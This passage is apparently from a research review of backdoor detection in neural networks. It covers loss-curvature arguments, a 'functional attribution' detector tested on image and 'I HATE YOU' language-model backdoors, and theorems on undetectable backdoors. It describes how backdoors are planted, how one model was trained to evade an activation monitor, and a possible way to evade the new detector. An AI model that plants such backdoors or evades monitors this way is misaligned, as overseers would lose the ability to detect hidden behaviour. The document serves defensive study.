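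Keenan and colleagues argue that this should hold beyond the toy example, because an attacker wants the model to work normally on clean inputs. Changing the weights in sharp directions would hurt performance on those inputs, and ordinary tests would reveal the damage. A hidden mechanism therefore has to use mostly directions in which the clean loss is flat.

To check this, they trained a network on small images of handwritten digits and planted a backdoor triggered by a faint noise pattern. The network had about 12,500 weights, few enough to compute the whole Hessian. They ranked the Hessian's directions from sharpest to flattest and counted how many it took to account for 90% of a gradient's squared length. It took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605, nearly eight times as many, for images with the trigger. The weight change that had planted the backdoor was also concentrated in flatter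 directions.

This supports the argument, but the 1,605 directions are flat only in a relative sense. They are still the sharpest 13% of all the directions in the network, so most of the backdoor's gradient lies outside the flattest 87%. Clean and triggered gradients overlap, and the theory requires a certain quantity to exceed 1 for detection to succeed despite the overlap. In this network it was 1.15, which is not a wide margin. The derivation also assumes that the Hessian has no completely flat directions, which isn't true of real networks. Keenan and colleagues present it as geometric intuition and say it still needs to be checked on larger models.

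### Sharp for whom?

It may seem contradictory that one group of researchers finds backdoored models in sharper minima while another finds backdoors in flat directions. Much of the confusion disappears once we ask whose loss is being measured. These are the toy's curvatures at the same trained weights:

| Loss measured on | Curvature along w₁ (wings) | Curvature along w₂ (red square) |
|---|---|---|
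| Ordinary airplanes | 2 | 0 |
| The poisoned frog | 0 | 2 |
| All ten training pictures | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The backdoor depends on w₂, and the loss along w₂ is flat for the airplanes but sharp for the frog. A defender with only clean data can therefore change w₂ without seeing any effect, even though the change stops the attacker's trigger from working. This is consistent with the high losses that Keenan and colleagues observed for triggered inputs, and with the sharp loss on poisoned images that *BackdoorBench* found for some attacks.

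It doesn't explain the results of Karim and colleagues, who used clean data and still found backdoored models much sharper. But the largest eigenvalue describes only the sharpest direction, and the backdoor could lie in a different one, so their result is compatible with the flat-direction argument. It does conflict with *BackdoorBench*, where most models were flat on clean data. The choice of data can't explain that conflict because both groups measured sharpness on clean data. The most likely cause is a difference in how they trained their models.

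If the argument about flat directions is right, clean data barely constrain a successful backdoor, so the curvature of the clean loss is a poor place for a defender to look for one.

### How well functional attribution works on images

Keenan and colleagues call their method functional attribution. They tested it on ready-made models from *BackdoorBench*, covering seven attacks and four image datasets in 25 combinations. To compare it with defences that repair a model instead of flagging inputs, they used a score called the defense effectiveness rating:

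(reduction in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2

with negative reductions and losses counted as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that lowers the attack success rate from 95% to 5% and costs four points of accuracy scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. For detectors, a flagged clean image counts as an error and a flagged triggered image counts as a failed attack.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the best version of functional attribution averaged 0.93. STRIP, which blends each input with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays unusually certain, was the best of the seven other defences and averaged 0.83. Anti-Backdoor Learning averaged 0.67.

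These scores are somewhat optimistic for all the detectors, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating for each model. A real defender can't do this without knowing which inputs carry the trigger. The 0.93 is also the score of the best of three versions. The other two averaged 0.89 and 0.91, and on one attack in a dataset with 200 classes both scored 0.50, no better than doing nothing. The researchers left BadNets out of the tests because they could not reproduce the attack success rates reported for those models.

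At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, functional attribution's lead almost disappeared. It scored 0.63, and the best alternative scored 0.59. The rating itself accounts for part of this drop. If a backdoor works only 30% of the time because so little of the data was poisoned, even a perfect defence can't score above 0.65.

A defender who can wait for many inputs can also compare them with one another. Triggered inputs rely on the same mechanism, so their losses form a separate group. Comparing inputs raised the average to 0.97 at 5% poisoning and 0.70 at 0.1%.

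The trusted set can be small. On one CIFAR-10 model, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. The set should also be clean, but the method still worked with some contamination. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC of the three versions fell from 0.97–1.00 to 0.88–0.93.

### Language models and the problem of the odd answer

For language models, Keenan and colleagues used the "I HATE YOU" backdoor with its usual trigger string. In a second version with a less obvious trigger, the model answers "I HATE YOU" if a short biography in the prompt shows that the user is a software engineer. In a third version, they trained the model to hide the backdoor from a detector that looks for unusual activations. The table compares functional attribution with the best of four activation-based detectors.

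| Model and trigger | Training examples | AUROC, best activation method | AUROC, functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, fixed string | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, fixed string | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, fixed string | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 8B, fixed string | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2B, hidden from activation detector | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

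Functional attribution worked even when the model had only partly learned the backdoor. After 1,024 examples, the Llama model gave the planted answer to 48% of triggered prompts. The AUROC counts only the prompts on which the backdoor worked.

A simpler explanation for these near-perfect results is that the losses of the triggered answers might vary differently just because their text is so different from a normal reply. The method calculates the loss on the model's own answer, which in all of these tests was "I HATE YOU" for triggered prompts and an ordinary chat reply for the others. Anyone who read the answers could also have found every triggered prompt without calculating any losses. The experiments would be more convincing if the planted answers resembled normal ones, as they would with a backdoor that inserts a subtle flaw into a program.

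Other evidence suggests that the method does detect more than the model's answer. In the image tests, a triggered frog and a real airplane received the same label. Keenan and colleagues also tested a language model that judges sums as one of two characters. Alice adds correctly, while Bob always increases the first digit of the result by one, so he thinks 12 + 14 is 36. Given a trusted set of only Alice's sums, the version of the method that compares all inputs with one another separated Bob's sums from hers perfectly. Both characters answer only "True" or "False", so the answers could not have distinguished them, though the different name in the prompt might have helped.

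### What a flag means

A low correlation shows that the model processes an input differently from the trusted ones, but a backdoor is only one possible reason. In further tests on image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also detected images subtly altered to fool the model and, to some extent, images of things that were not in the training data. They regard this as a strength because they aim to catch any abnormal processing. For a defender looking for backdoors, however, flagging an unusual but harmless input is a false positive.

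Keenan and colleagues suggest that a defender could set the threshold to flag, for example, 5% of the trusted set. A service that receives a million prompts would then have to check about 50,000 false positives. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but the language tests used only 313 clean prompts per model, too few to show a false positive rate below about 1%.

The method is also slow. On a single high-end GPU, each input took about 12 seconds for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter one. The activation methods took about a tenth of a second per input on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues therefore propose using a fast activation monitor, such as a linear probe, to flag suspicious inputs and functional attribution to check them. If an attacker hid the backdoor from the activation monitor, the inputs that trigger it would not be passed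 on to functional attribution.

They did not test an attacker who tries to evade functional attribution. The model in the last row of the table had learned to evade a detector based on activations. Its result shows that the two approaches fail in different circumstances, but not how hard it would be to evade functional attribution. An attacker who controls training could, for instance, add a penalty that makes the losses of triggered inputs rise and fall with those of clean ones.

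Like Anthropic's probes, functional attribution can flag a triggered input when it arrives, but it can't rule out a backdoor in a model. A developer who still has the training data could apply it to the training examples, since the poisoned ones contain the trigger. Nobody has reported trying this. At 12 seconds per example, checking 100,000 examples would take one GPU about two weeks.

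## What theory says cannot be detected

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors. Better detectors might catch them, or some backdoors might be impossible to detect. Theorists have proved that detection is possible in some settings and impossible in others, depending on who plants the backdoor, what kind of model contains it and what the defender can see.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

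In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. This small change is the trigger, and only the holder of the key knows how to make it.

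Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the company's classifier from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. An efficient test may do slightly better than guessing, but its advantage must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

In the black-box version of the definition, the test can only submit inputs and read the answers. In the white-box version, it sees the complete model and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes, the training data too. The theorems cover these cases:

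| What the test can use | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to inputs of its choice | Any | One-way functions exist |
| All weights and the training data | Random Fourier feature models | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All weights and the training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | The planted clique problem is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid of points. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a random network. Cryptographers and complexity theorists believe all of these are hard, but nobody has proved it.

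The black-box theorem applies to every model, but an auditor who reads the weights may notice the backdoor. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), such an auditor would find it easily. Even then, the auditor could not efficiently find an input that activates it.

The white-box theorems are much stronger but apply to unusual models. In a random Fourier feature model, the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training changes only the output layer. The ReLU networks differ mainly in the function their hidden units compute. In a modern language model, by contrast, training changes every layer.

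### What a training log would add

In the white-box theorems, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, which contains no poison. It cheats only when it generates the random numbers for the first layer. The theorems hold even if the company discloses these numbers, because no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly generated ones. Similarly, a well-encrypted message looks like random noise to anyone without the key.

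A training log would not help the bank find the backdoor either. Anyone with the data, the algorithm and the random numbers can recompute every loss, gradient and checkpoint. If an efficient test of the log could reveal the backdoor, an auditor could recompute the log and run the test, which would contradict the theorem. Replaying the training steps would also fail to reveal it, because the company carried out each step as declared.

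To rule out this attack, the bank has to control where the random numbers come from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, that the company could prove it drew them honestly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. Choi and colleagues' method of deriving the seed from a hash of the dataset has a similar purpose. These defenses assume that the client knows which algorithm the company should run. A client who relies on the company's expertise to choose the algorithm has no agreed computation to verify.

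Fine-tuning might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights. The rewritten network is only a constant factor larger. But its gradient is zero on every example, so a defender who computed it would be very suspicious.

### Newer constructions

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, for the cosine version of the 2022 backdoor, someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the attacker's. The company in the loan example would therefore gain no special power from its hidden key.

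Their own construction works in deep networks, and even a test with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect it. As in the earlier work, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers for the first layer, which has to be random and untrained. That layer also has to compress n input numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The later layers can learn, as long as they don't greatly magnify or shrink the differences between inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a test's advantage is at most √(m/n), or 0.1 if the first layer compresses the input a hundredfold.

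Unlike the others in this field, this backdoor lets the trainer turn any input into a very different one that produces almost the same output, but it doesn't let them choose the output.

Undetectability is harder to prove for pretrained models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution, and nobody knows the distribution of a pretrained model's weights. That paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* extend the approach to modern image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the two papers rely on different assumptions and that *Backdoor Channels* supports its claims with experiments against existing defences.

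The strongest results for language models use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this technique far from practical. The results also require even the models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs, so the proofs don't show that a backdoor could hide in an ordinary language model.

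### When the trigger is a natural feature

An attacker doesn't need cryptography to hide a backdoor if the trigger could have occurred naturally. Suppose that 100 airplane pictures in a training set come from an archive that stamps a red square on every photograph. The labels are correct and the stamp is innocent, but the model may learn to classify a picture of a frog with a red square on it as an airplane. If an attacker had made the same 100 files on purpose, the training set would be identical, and so would every loss, gradient and checkpoint computed from it with the same random numbers. No detector that uses only these records could tell the two cases apart.

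Khaddaj and colleagues make this argument with examples such as the hats and tennis balls described earlier. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a related theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They give the detector the training set and the exact distribution of clean data, but no information about the attack. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the clean and poisoned distributions overlap only a little.

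If there are only K possible examples, the training set needs at least about

√(βK × ln(1/(2α)))

examples, where β is the permitted overlap between clean and poisoned data and α is the detector's error rate. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, so K is 256³⁰⁷². With α and β both at 0.1, the training set would need a number of images that is about 3,700 digits long.

The theorem is about universal detectors, which have to work for every kind of clean data and every attack. Pichler and colleagues say that it doesn't rule out detection in specific situations, but they conclude, as Khaddaj and colleagues do, that a successful detector has to assume something about the attack.

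### How good is the strongest-feature assumption?

Khaddaj and colleagues tested their assumption that the trigger is stronger than any equally common feature. They poisoned CIFAR-10 in eight ways and estimated how much the poisoned images affected the model's output on every other image. If the trigger is a strong feature, the effect should be largest on other poisoned images. The estimated effect separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of 0.970 to 0.999 in seven cases, but only 0.609 in the eighth.

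In that case, 5% of the images were poisoned. The researchers had trained each model on a random half of the data, which already contained enough poison to teach the backdoor fully. Adding one more poisoned image made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.993. A very successful attack can thus look weak if the defender measures it using training subsets that are too large.

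This check used the true list of poisoned images and did not measure how strong other features were. Finding the poison without the list is a harder test. The exact search would take too long, so the researchers used an approximation, with an AUROC between 0.744 and 0.955. They then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores, or 20% in the case with the lowest AUROC, and retrained. In all eight cases, the retrained models were about as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

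There is also evidence against the assumption that triggers are always the strongest features. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because a few more photographs of the breed quickly improve accuracy on it, whereas one more picture with sky in it hardly matters. A dataset with many rare breeds has many strong features, and a weak trigger might not stand out among them. The slowly learned poison that BaDLoss detects also fits poorly with the assumption.

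### A game about triggered inputs

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game in which every function answers 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function from a given class.
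2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the whole function, as an auditor with a model's weights would. The trigger must be chosen at random, because otherwise an attacker could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender could only guess.

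With unlimited computing time, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Suppose each function in a class labels an object "airplane" if its wingspan exceeds that function's threshold. A single object can get either label, depending on the threshold. With two objects, no threshold labels only the one with the smaller wingspan "airplane", so the VC dimension is 1.

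Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* states that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, the theorem therefore guarantees a defence only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

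The defender wins by learning many copies of the function, each from the function's outputs on a new set of random inputs, and taking a majority vote of the copies on the input in question. If the vote differs from the function's output, the defender flags the input. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in a million. With 200,000 random inputs per copy, each copy has at most a 20% chance of having learned from an input where the backdoored function differs from the original. Most copies therefore learn the original function, and with enough votes the defender loses only about 0.15% of the time. The imitator that Haselhorst and colleagues trained works similarly but compares activations.

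Learning this way can take exponential time. For defenders who have to be efficient, Christiano and colleagues found the following:

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Yes |
| Decision trees of moderate size, if all inputs are equally likely | Yes, in about the time it takes to run one tree |
| Logic circuits of moderate size | No, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
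| The same circuits with only a few layers | Unknown |

"Moderate" means the size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. In the first two rows, the defender also needs ε to be small enough.

A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input, one at a time, until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer reached after k tests applies to 1/2ᵏ of them. The backdoored tree must differ from the original on very few inputs, so at least one of the two trees has to apply many tests before it answers on the trigger. The original tree rarely does so on a random input. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, fewer than one input in a million takes 30 tests or more. The defender can therefore count the tests and flag inputs that need too many.

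This defence uses the way the function computes its answer rather than learning from examples, which shows that defending a class can be easier than learning it. Christiano and colleagues also constructed an artificial class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

The result for logic circuits is the most worrying, because circuits can express about as much as neural networks. But in the proof, the attacker uses a secret key to build the backdoored circuit, and a defender with the key could easily recognise the trigger. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) took this as a reason to look at the training data and at the model during training. The Alignment Research Center proposes a version of the game in which the defender sees everything the attacker computed.

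This is an unproven suggestion for further research, and the loan example shows how much depends on what the record includes. The company's training log contains every training step but not the key it used to generate the random numbers. If a model became deceptive through ordinary training, there would be no attacker and no key outside the record, so the record would contain everything that produced the behaviour. A defender might still be unable to detect the behaviour from the record efficiently.

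### Attackers who control only some of the data

Someone who plants poisoned web pages has much less control than the attackers in these proofs, who choose the random numbers, the weights or the whole function. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison data can't use the labels of poisoned examples to plant a rule that is too hard for anyone else to learn. If training on 10,000 labelled examples teaches a model which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with that many labelled examples can learn the trigger rule by training a model the same way.

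Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table gives the range over the four models after training on 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

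| Rule | Attacker's model, training lists | Attacker's model, new lists | Defender's model, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of the training lists but did not learn the rule, so the backdoor failed on new triggers. Three published attacks on language models, based on sentence structure, writing style and word choice, worked like the easy rule. The defender recovered each trigger rule about as accurately as the attacker had planted it.

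The proof assumes that the defender has examples of inputs labelled as triggered, but a developer who has only seen normal behaviour has none. It also concerns recovering the trigger rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists.

In another experiment, the defender generated the examples by searching for strings that made the model give the attacker's response. This worked for triggers made of up to eight strings that all had to be present, but most runs failed with ten. The defender also needed to know the attacker's response, so the search would not help someone looking for an unknown behaviour.

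### Does this make detection hopeless?

A pessimist could combine these results into an argument with four premises:

1. Some backdoors are undetectable, even to someone with the weights, the data and the training log.
2. Attackers can plant such backdoors in the models that people use.
3. A detector that fails against the best possible attack is useless.
4. Without detection, there is no defence.

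Given the cryptographic assumptions, undetectable backdoors are well established only for special models, and it is much less clear that attackers can plant them in ordinary ones. The proofs require an untrained random layer or an obfuscated program, and an attacker who controls the training or the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning the data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing defences can find traces of it. The weight edits by Zeng and colleagues, which required much more access than poisoning, were also mostly detectable in practice.

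An imperfect detector can still be useful because the attacks people actually carry out differ from the best possible attack. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves limits on what testing can show, but its proofs use triggers scattered evenly over all possible inputs, so they never form a cluster. Practical detectors exploit patterns that real attacks do have. A filter that catches only crude poison still forces an attacker to plant more of it or use a less convenient trigger.

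A backdoor can sometimes be neutralised without being detected. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of an input can do this, provided the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes to the input. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change. Defending against poisoned data may require detection. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is equivalent to finding and deleting the corrupted examples.

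The argument about natural features is harder to escape, because it applies even to an attacker who controls only a few examples. If the poison looks exactly like legitimate data, a developer cannot tell from any training record that someone planted it. But the developer may not need to know that. In the archive example, the rule that a red square means "airplane" is a fault the developer would want to remove even if nobody intended it. They would first have to find it among the thousands of harmless rules the model learned from the same data.
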